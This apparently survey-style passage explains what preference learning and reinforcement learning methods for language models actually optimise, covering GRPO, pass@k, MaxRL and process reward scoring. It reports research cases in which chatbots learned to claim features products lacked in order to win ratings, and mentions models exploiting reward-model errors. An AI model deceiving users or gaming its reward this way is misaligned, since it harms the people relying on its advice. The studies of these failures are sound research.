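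*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of fitting summed rewards when people judge by regret. The fitted "reward" is then the negative of each action's regret. With a perfect fit, an agent that adds up these scores still chooses well, because the best actions score 0 and all others score less. A lucky outcome doesn't raise an action's score either, because the raters have already averaged over luck. But if the raters were cautious about gambles, the scores will include that caution, and an agent that maximises their plain average will act cautiously.

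The choice between these accounts matters little for most chatbots, because raters compare complete answers to the same prompt, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences largely disappear when there is only one decision. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes a similar equivalence in environments without chance, for full trajectories that start and end in the same states.

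The accounts differ again when people judge unfinished reasoning, as they may when labelling data for process reward models. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that a rater imagines how the reasoning will continue and compares it with what the model could have written instead. Their training method scores a step by its regret, which they calculate from the behaviour of the model that wrote it. They report consistent gains on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data. These gains support the method but are only indirect evidence about how raters think.

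### Giving some moments more weight

People may also care more about some moments than others. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces the plain sum with

Σ wₜ × r(everything in the segment up to step t)

The reward at each step can depend on the past, and the weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment. *PEARL* (2023), which builds on this model, explains that the weights come from self-attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a transformer's input influences the result.

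Suppose a rater cares mostly about endings and weights a path's three steps 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Path R, which ends badly, then scores −1.2 and path S scores 3, so the rater chooses S 98.5% of the time. With equal weights, R would score 2 and S would score 3, and the rater would choose S only 73% of the time.

An agent trained on the learned rewards may not use these weights. In a related model, *PrefMMT* (2024), the network reads a sliding window of recent steps, and the agent receives only the last reward in the window. Training then adds these rewards up in the usual way. An event can therefore count for more or less in the agent's return than it did in the human judgement.

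Learned weights can also work poorly on long episodes. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the Preference Transformer with a simple network that scores each step separately, using a 712-step run of the one-legged robot Hopper. The simple network's rewards clearly followed the robot's jumps, landings and fall. The transformer's rewards barely reflected these events and repeated every 200 steps for most of the run. The researchers attribute this to the transformer's difficulty with sequences of unfamiliar length.

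### When raters differ for unseen reasons

A reward model usually learns from many people's choices, but its input doesn't identify who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received or a passing mood.

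Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university, is vital to some users and a slight nuisance to the rest. If 80% of raters have high incomes and prefer other content, the grant information scores 1.4 lower than that content. The gap would be the same even if the grants were worth ten times as much to the other 20%.

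With more than two options, even the majority's favorite may not get the highest learned reward. Suppose raters compare three answers, and every pair comes up equally often. Sixty percent of the raters want a long answer, while the other 40% find it useless.

| Answer | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
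| Short | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 0.3 |
| Short, with a mistake | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | −1.2 |

The long answer has by far the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the short answer gets the highest score, because everyone prefers it to the version with a mistake. Without that third answer, the long one would come first. A developer can therefore change the ranking of two good answers by adding a bad one to the data.

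Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data of this kind, the model always ranks options by their average share of comparisons won, a voting rule called the Borda count. This is equivalent to averaging the percentiles at which raters would place each option among all the options. In effect, the method applies a curve to each person's utility before averaging, so strong feelings count for less. That hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme wishes. Raters, like voters in other elections, can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

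The ranking matches average utility if the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every option. But no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, because they do not show how much each person cares.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts

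P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the rater prefers A 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, the probability falls to 59%. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. The spread represents disagreement from hidden context, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

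The formula treats the two scores as independent, although the same rater judges both answers. A rater who likes short answers will like both if both are short, and the model cannot represent this correlation.

The main test used a public dataset in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models had no information about which instruction a rater had followed. The test measured how often a model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. It also measured how often the model's scores matched human judgements of helpfulness.

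| Model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, judged by a low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
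| Fixed scores, judged by a low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the score that an answer falls below only 1% of the time. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when judged by their means. The benefit came from the cautious rule, which marks down answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. This caution applies to disagreement between standards, and does not show that the model treats chance in the world cautiously. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

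### Bending the scores before training

Developers can also make training more cautious by applying a concave function to ordinary scores. Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the raw score is the right utility. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) start with the goal of a trained model that produces only the good answers among those its starting model would give. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer. The probability of that preference is σ(r − r_ref).

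If the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(u), where u is the utility. This factor equals the probability that the answer is good if

u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

The log-sigmoid transformation is almost a straight line far below the reference score and flattens out towards 0 above it. Raising a score from 4 below the reference to 3 below adds 0.97 to the transformed score, while raising it from 4 above to 5 above adds only 0.01. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. A model trained on transformed scores therefore gains little from pushing one answer's score very high. Very high scores are often a sign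 that the model is exploiting errors in the reward model.

Training on the average of the transformed scores is risk-averse in the raw score. An even chance of scoring 4 above or 4 below the reference counts the same as a certain score about 1.9 below it, even though the gamble's average raw score equals the reference.

The transformation also changes the meaning of adding scores for different criteria. Each u is the logarithm of a probability, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good by every criterion. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores have the same sum. The transformed scores give the first answer a probability of 0.81 of being good by both criteria and the second 0.45, so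 training favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed scores gave better results than raw ones at every distance from the starting model. Models trained on raw scores tended to answer in lists or tell users to see a doctor or therapist, because the reward models gave higher scores to such answers. The transformation reduced both habits. It needs a suitable reference value for each prompt, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Using a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than raw scores.

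### Scoring uncertain plans

A user might ask a chatbot for a plan that could turn out well or badly. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require the plan's score to equal the average of the scores its possible outcomes would get. If raters read only the plan, its score reflects how they weigh the risks. If raters see how the plan turned out but the reward model doesn't, the outcome is hidden context, and the score depends on how often the plan wins comparisons.

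Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a case like this with options numbered between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number, while the rest had a utility of either twice their number or zero, with equal chance. Each option's average utility therefore equaled its number. Standard preference learning followed the Borda count instead of the average, and the Borda count ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4, even though option 0.9 has more than twice the average utility.

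The model would look risk-averse in that simulation, but other odds can make it look reckless. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of gaining 2 and a 40% chance of losing 100, and the alternative is a certain gain of 1. Raters who see the outcome prefer the plan 60% of the time, so the model gives it the higher score even though its average outcome is −38.8.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied raters who know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and ran each of its possible actions 50 times to get a distribution of outcomes. Simulated users then compared the actions, some by average utility and others according to prospect theory. The most risk-sensitive users treated a 1% chance as if it were about 12% and tripled the weight of losses.

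A learner that assumed users average over possible outcomes did best with users who did so, and a learner that assumed prospect theory did better with the other users. The first learner can account for a user avoiding a 1% risk of collision only by greatly overestimating how bad the user thinks a collision is. That inflated penalty would be far too large for an action with a 50% risk, which the same users treat as about 43%. All of these users were simulated, so the results show how a wrong assumption harms learning, but not which assumption fits people.

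None of these studies directly tests the question on a reward model trained on human choices. A direct test would have the model score a description of a gamble and a description of each possible outcome, then compare the gamble's score with the average of the outcomes' scores. The scores would have to be on the same scale as in later training, because the log-sigmoid transformation keeps the ranking of answers to a prompt but changes the averages.

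### Rating before or after the consequences

Raters who judge advice immediately have to predict its consequences, and the advice itself can distort their predictions. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. When training used immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual utility fell, because the chatbot learned to claim features the products lacked.

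An alternative is hindsight simulation. After the chatbot gives advice, a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the customer's needs, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot cannot gain by raising false hopes, because its claims do not affect the simulated outcome.

A language model generated the training data by playing both customer and rater. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying a product that did not meet the customer's need, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

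| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought.

In this task a product either has the feature or lacks it, so hindsight mainly corrects false beliefs. When a plan's outcome depends on chance, simulating only one outcome would make the rating depend on luck again. Liang and colleagues define the value of advice as an average over simulated outcomes, but they collect feedback as comparisons, which show how often one option beats another. The plan with a 40% chance of losing 100 would still win 60% of its comparisons with the certain outcome of 1. Siththaranjan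 and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares learns their average, so such ratings would avoid this problem if they measured utility accurately.

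## Training language models on right-or-wrong rewards: what is being maximised

When a verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a language model's expected reward on a prompt is the probability p that a sampled answer is right. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over all prompts. Several popular methods maximise the average of some other function of p, often because their designers adjusted the training updates to reduce noise.

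### How the weights on answers determine the objective

In each of these methods, the model samples M answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and a formula gives each answer a weight. The weight multiplies the gradient of the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is the direction to move the network's parameters to make that answer more likely. A negative weight reverses the direction and makes the answer less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so there is no need to divide the reward among steps.

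Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such updates maximise. The oldest method, REINFORCE, gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. Averaged over the model's sampling, its update is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇p,

where π(y) is the probability of answer y and both sums run over the right answers. REINFORCE therefore climbs p itself.

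In other methods, an answer's weight also depends on how the other answers turned out. Suppose s of the other M − 1 answers are right, and a right answer then gets the weight bₛ and a wrong one aₛ. Any change that raises the total probability of right answers lowers that of wrong answers by the same amount, so the average update is (bₛ − aₛ)∇p. Averaging over s gives

average update = h′(p)∇p, where h′(p) = Σ (bₛ − aₛ) × P(s).

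P(s), the probability that exactly s of the other answers are right, depends only on p. By the chain rule, h′(p)∇p is the gradient of h(p), so training performs gradient ascent on h(p). If right answers always get more weight than wrong ones, h is increasing.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages the gradients of the right ones. If s other answers are right, each right answer has a weight of M/(s + 1), and averaging this weight over s gives h′(p) = [1 − (1 − p)^M]/p. With many samples, this is close to 1/p, the derivative of log p. To maximise exactly log p, a developer can keep sampling until the model has produced a fixed number of right answers.

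Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each answer with the others given to the same prompt:

weight = (reward − mean reward)/(standard deviation of rewards + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

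When M is large, subtracting the mean makes little difference to the average update, but dividing by the standard deviation matters. For a right-or-wrong reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reached the same result independently in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

The arcsine only approximates what GRPO maximises in practice. With eight answers per prompt and a negligible ε, h′(0.1) is about 2.3 instead of 3.3, and a larger ε brings the objective closer to plain p. The derivation also assumes a single update on each batch of answers. Many implementations reuse a batch for several updates and clip large changes, so the derivation no longer holds exactly.

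### Hard prompts and easy prompts

Suppose the model answers a hard prompt in the training data correctly 10% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time. The derivative h′(p) is how much a small gain in p counts in training. The last row of the table is for pass@4, the probability that at least one of four answers is right.

| Function that training climbs | h′ at p = 0.1 | h′ at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
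| p (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 |
| log p (rejection sampling, many samples) | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO, many samples) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 − (1 − p)⁴ (pass@4) | 2.9 | 0.004 |

With log p, a gain of one percentage point on the hard prompt counts nine times as much as the same gain on the easy one. With pass@4 it counts 729 times as much, because four attempts at the easy prompt almost always include a right answer already. GRPO gives the two gains equal weight, but more than it gives a gain at p = 0.5, where h′ is only 2.

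This can be reconciled with the common description of GRPO as concentrating on prompts of middling difficulty, because ∇p also varies with p. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the update as the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers, multiplied by an effective weight, p(1 − p)h′(p). For GRPO, this weight is 0.3 on both the hard and the easy prompt and 0.5 on a prompt at p = 0.5. For log p, it is 0.9 on the hard prompt and 0.1 on the easy one.

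Developers sometimes change h without describing it that way. The team behind Kimi 1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, sampled each training prompt in proportion to its failure rate, 1 − p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that adding this rule to GRPO changes h to arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). The derivative of this function is 3 on the hard prompt and 0.33 on the easy one.

On a single prompt, every increasing h ranks models in the same order. A model that is right 60% of the time ranks above one that is right 50% of the time, whether training maximises p, log p or pass@4. A curved h can therefore look like a utility function without representing any attitude to risk. A utility function u applies to each outcome before averaging over chance, whereas h applies to p, after the averaging. With only two outcomes, expected utility is u(0) + p[u(1) − u(0)], which is a straight line in p for any u.

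h does change how much priority one prompt gets over another. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Their average p is the same. Pass@4 scores A higher, at 0.94 to 0.5, and log p gives B a score of negative infinity. GRPO's arcsine rates them equally because it is symmetric around p = 0.5. A user who asks one of the two questions at random, once, succeeds half the time with either model. Preferring A is therefore closer to a dislike of inequality between prompts than to a dislike of gambles.

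The choice of h can also affect how varied the answers are. If h′ is tiny at high p, training on a prompt barely changes the model once it usually solves that prompt, so alternative answers keep some of their probability. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe a variant of GRPO with a bonus for uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. If the bonus is large enough, h peaks below p = 1, so maximising h would mean leaving some answers wrong.

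### Training for several attempts

Developers often let a model try a problem k times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of solving the problem is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case where one attempt's success changes the result.

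In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call pass@k a "risk-seeking" objective and contrast it with the risk-neutral average reward that training usually maximises. The label is misleading when rewards are right-or-wrong, because pass@k and the average reward both increase with p, the probability that a single answer is correct.

The simplest way to train for pass@k is to sample k answers and reward all of them if any is right. Zhang and colleagues call this problem "hitchhiking", because wrong answers get rewarded for appearing beside a right one. If each answer has probability p = 0.1 of being right and k = 4, about 71% of the answers in successful groups are wrong. Over many groups these undeserved rewards cancel out, but they make each update noisier.

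RSPO samples a larger number of answers, n, and rewards only the right ones. To weight a right answer, it considers every possible group of k − 1 answers from the other n − 1, finds the fraction of groups that contain no right answer, and multiplies that fraction by k. With n = 16 and k = 4, the weight is 3.2 if two answers are right and 0.009 if 13 are. If 14 or more are right, the weight is 0, because any group of three others must include a right answer. On average, this weighting gives exactly the gradient of pass@k.

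Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with 16 answers per prompt and k set to 2, 4 or 8. On five mathematics benchmarks, RSPO consistently beat the group method, which got worse as k increased. RSPO tended to do best when k was the same in training and testing. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, training with k = 1 gave the best pass@1 and training with k = 8 gave the best pass@8. Training with larger k also kept the model's answers more varied. The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model and on two newer problem sets that the models could not have seen in training.

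Other estimators of the same gradient differ in how noisy they are. PKPO, by Walder and Karkhanis, weights each answer by how much it is expected to improve on the best of k − 1 others, so no weight is negative. MaxPO, introduced by Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, subtracts a baseline so that the weights in each batch add up to zero. An answer's weight is the average best reward in groups of k that contain it minus the average best reward in groups of k that do not. If one of four answers is right and k = 2, both methods give the right answer a weight of 1, but PKPO gives each wrong answer 0 and MaxPO gives each −1/3.

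Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with PKPO, MaxPO raised average pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the Llama model, estimated gradient noise was 77.4% lower by the end of training. GRPO remained competitive when the test allowed very few attempts.

Training a model to get a right answer within several attempts can make it worse at getting the answer right the first time. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conflict arises between prompts, since one network has to answer them all. It can't arise on a single prompt, where pass@k rises whenever p does. Suppose an update raises p by one point on the hard prompt and lowers it by three on the easy one. Average p falls by one point, but pass@4 rises by almost three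 points on the hard prompt and hardly changes on the easy one, so training for pass@4 makes this update.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen by 1.65 points to 85.45%, while pass@1 had fallen by 2.40 points to 67.67%. The gradients of the two objectives pointed in slightly similar directions at first, but they conflicted by step 125 and remained in conflict. In another model, 29 hard prompts outweighed 627 easy ones, but for this comparison the researchers had removed all prompts of medium difficulty, which makes the contrast larger than in ordinary training.

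### Maximum likelihood: every number of attempts at once

Training for pass@k requires choosing k in advance. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by returning to log p, which has a standard expansion:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients therefore gives

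∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

On the hard prompt, the terms have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to the 10 in the table. On the easy prompt, the weights are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which add up to 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

The name comes from the usual way of training a classifier, which maximises the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A language model that reasons before it answers is hard to train that way, because a vast number of chains of reasoning can lead to the correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from samples. Their basic estimator, which also appears in Davis and Recht's analysis of rejection sampling, sums the gradients of the right answers and divides by the number of right answers, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of all answers.

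With N answers per prompt, the estimator covers exactly the first N terms of the series. The weight on the hard prompt is 1 with one answer, 3.4 with four and 8.1 with 16. In REINFORCE, extra samples only make the estimate less noisy, but here they also change the objective. *RL2ML* (2026) constructs other objectives between p and log p that keep this exact match between the number of samples and the objective.

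In practice, the method also subtracts the mean reward, so an answer's weight becomes (reward − mean)/mean. This is a one-line change to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation instead. If one of 16 answers is right, that answer gets a weight of 15, compared with 3.9 under GRPO.

Tajwar and colleagues call the method MaxRL. They compared it on tasks of increasing size with GRPO and RLOO, a less noisy version of REINFORCE that also maximises p.

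- On ImageNet, an image classification task where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible, MaxRL came close to it when given enough samples. REINFORCE made little progress.
- In a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128. MaxRL with 16 attempts beat GRPO with 128.
- A model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about ten passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at about 30 and reached a higher peak, with much less loss of pass@k.
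- Two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. To reach the same pass@k, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples, assuming a perfect checker to pick out the right answer.

MaxRL also produced at least one right answer for more of the training prompts, while GRPO and RLOO tended to push the success rate on each prompt towards 0 or 1. These methods learn nothing from a prompt whose success rate is stuck at 0, so which prompts training favours early on can limit what the model learns later.

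### Is any function better than p?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. If a network is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, every increasing h is maximised when p = 1 on all prompts. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which give similar results when there is enough data. They accept that h may affect the course of training and that the best choice may vary with the task.

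Some evidence supports their doubt. Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a study by Khatri and colleagues that found RLOO competitive with GRPO. Heckel and colleagues compared GRPO and RLOO with methods that give hard prompts more weight, starting from models that were already good at reasoning. On a standard set of competition problems, all the methods raised accuracy from 0.38 to between 0.53 and 0.56, with no meaningful difference. The results were similar for a second model on another dataset.

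However, the choice mattered when Heckel and colleagues started from a model that had not yet been trained to reason. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy began at about 0.025 and levelled off at about 0.74 with GRPO and RLOO, but reached about 0.80 with weights of 1/p and similar formulas. The methods performed alike for the first 150 to 200 steps, then only those that gave hard prompts more weight kept improving. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K.

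They also offer a theoretical reason. In an idealised model of training on one prompt, with the same total budget for each weighting, GRPO's weights reach a target success rate in the fewest updates. But when right answers are rare, most of the computation goes into sampling enough answers to find one. If the calculation includes sampling, the best weight is 1/(p√(1 − p)), which is close to 1/p on hard prompts. Two functions with the same maximum can therefore take very different amounts of computation to maximise.

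Not all of the improvement on the puzzles comes from h. When all the sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, Heckel and colleagues' methods also make those answers less likely, and removing this feature made the results worse. Tajwar and colleagues found the opposite for an almost identical formula, which worked better when it ignored such prompts. Heckel and colleagues also had to ignore them at the start of training on GSM8K, when the sampled answers to nearly every prompt were all wrong.

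The doubt is therefore most justified for a capable model that gets one attempt per question. It is much less so when the model starts with few successes or gets many attempts, because training stops long before p reaches 1 on every prompt. Pass@8 training left the model less accurate on a single attempt, so the choice of objective can also do harm.

### When rewards have more than two levels

Many rewards are graded, such as the speed of a program, the share of tests it passes or the score from a reward model. With these rewards, a single probability no longer describes how well a model does on a prompt. Two models can have the same average reward but different spreads, so which one is better can depend on the objective, even on a single prompt.

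Max@k, the version of pass@k for graded rewards, is the expected best reward among k answers. Zhang and colleagues compare two policies with average rewards of 6 and 5. The expected best of two answers is 6 for the first policy and 7.5 for the second. These figures fit a first policy that always earns 6 and a second that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance. Training for max@2 favours the second policy, even though training for the average favours the first.

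Maximising max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers, is risk-seeking if the user will get only one answer. For a gamble with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, max@k equals Buchak's risk-weighted value with linear utility and r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. This r(p) is larger than p, so the better outcome counts for more than its probability. If the user instead sees k answers and keeps the best, maximising max@k is risk-neutral about the reward the user ends up with.

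Max@k can make occasional gambling worthwhile even when the gamble is much worse on average than the safe choice. In the choice between a sure 1 and the long shot (10 with probability 0.1, otherwise −10), a model that maximises the expected best of two attempts should take the long shot 10% of the time. The best of two then averages 1.09 instead of 1, because when one attempt is a losing long shot, the other is usually the sure 1. But the average reward of a single attempt drops from 1 to 0.1.

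Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to graded rewards. Their method, TailRL, treats every reward level τ between 0 and 1 as a separate pass mark. The average reward equals the area under the curve of P(reward > τ), and TailRL maximises the area under the logarithm of that curve. High levels that the model rarely reaches therefore get more weight. With N answers per prompt, the method climbs

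best of 1 + ½ × best of 2 + … + (1/N) × best of N,

where "best of k" stands for the expected best reward among k answers. Dividing the rewards in Zhang and colleagues' example by ten gives these values:

| Answers per prompt | Always earns 0.6 | Earns 0 or 1 with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The preferred policy changes when the developer samples three answers instead of two. Someone who increases N, the number of sampled answers, to get cleaner gradients would also make the model take more risks. The version of TailRL that the researchers use in practice subtracts the mean weight and covers one term fewer, so its preferred policy changes at four answers.

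The estimator divides one unit of credit at each reward level equally among the answers that exceed it. If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) points out that MaxRL's simpler rule of dividing by the number of successes does not apply here, because each level has its own number of successes.

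TailRL did well on tasks where good answers were rare. It learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise average reward failed. In a task of clicking the right place on a screen, it matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 128 to 256 times fewer samples. When the task was to make programs run faster, GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program, while the best of 1,024 TailRL answers ran 7.7 times as fast. Seeking rare successes has little downside here, because a developer can keep the fastest correct program and discard the rest.

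An extension to graded rewards can leave the attitude to gambles unchanged. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the logarithm of the average reward on each prompt. This still ranks policies on a single prompt by their average reward, and changes only the priorities between prompts.

GRPO is harder to classify because, as Heckel and colleagues note, its average update with graded rewards is not the gradient of any function. With many samples, that update is the gradient of the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation, and the mean no longer determines the standard deviation. Suppose the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the standard deviation is 0.1, which counts as a gain of 2. If the standard deviation then widens to 0.4 before the mean falls back to 0.4, the loss is only 0.5. Narrowing the standard deviation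 to 0.1 again returns the policy to its starting point with a net gain of 1.5, but any function of the policy would have the same value there as at the start.

GRPO can also change which of two options the model learns to choose when groups have few samples. If a group has only two answers, the better one always gets a weight of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference in reward. Suppose one option gives a sure reward of 1 and another gives 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The gamble is worth ten times as much on average, but it loses 90% of its comparisons with the sure reward, so GRPO trains the model to take the sure reward. With other odds, the same rule favours a reckless option, just as raters' comparisons favoured the plan with a 40% chance of losing 100.

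Larger groups weaken this effect, but the weight of a single answer in a group of M cannot exceed √(M − 1). In a group of 16, the weight is at most 3.9, however large the answer's reward is.

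## Scoring each step and combining the scores

A model trained only on final answers gets the same feedback for a solution that fails at the last of ten steps as for one that fails at the first. A process reward model scores each step, so the two solutions can get different feedback. The developer then needs a rule for combining the step scores into one number, and the best rule depends on what the scores mean.

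### Two kinds of step score

Some process reward models estimate the probability that a step is correct. Developers train them on solutions in which people have marked each step, as in PRM800K, a 2023 dataset. Others estimate the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers get such estimates without human labels. A language model, called the completer, continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd, another 2023 dataset, has labels of this kind.

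The two probabilities can differ a lot. A weak completer may fail to finish a solution that is right so far, while a strong one may correct a mistake. Ding and colleagues compared completers' labels with human labels on 3,400 solutions. Completers placed the first error too early mostly on questions they could rarely solve, and strong completers tended to place it too late on questions they could usually solve. For steps just before the apparent error, Ding and colleagues therefore divide the completer's success rate from that step by its success rate from the start of the question, and cap the result at 1. If a completer solves a question 40% of the time from the start and 30% of the time from a given step, that step scores 0.75.

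If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The minimum is a rougher rule that scores a solution by its weakest step. If each score is the probability that the solution will end well, the last score is the natural choice because it accounts for every earlier step. The mean and the sum treat scores as points, so strong steps can make up for a weak one.

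Suppose the five steps of a solution score 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95 for correctness. A second solution scores 0.8 at every step.

| Rule | Solution with a doubtful step | Rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.29 | 0.33 | rival |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.8 | rival |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.8 | doubtful step |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.8 | doubtful step |
| Sum | 4.1 | 4.0 | doubtful step |

The last score is a poor rule here, since a final step can follow correctly from a wrong number.

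Now suppose each score is the chance of ending well. A correct solution to a hard problem might score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 as it gets closer to the answer. The last score, 0.95, is a sensible score for the whole solution. The minimum, 0.2, only reflects how hard the problem looked at the start, and the product, 0.02, counts that difficulty again at every step. Adding the scores counts the same eventual success several times. Adding the changes between scores, as in Bowling and colleagues' reward for each change in utility, gives the last score minus the first.

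### Choosing among sampled answers

One use of these rules is to pick the best of several sampled answers. Researchers disagree on which rule is standard. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the minimum as the typical choice in work from 2023 onwards, while *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) names the sum and the mean.

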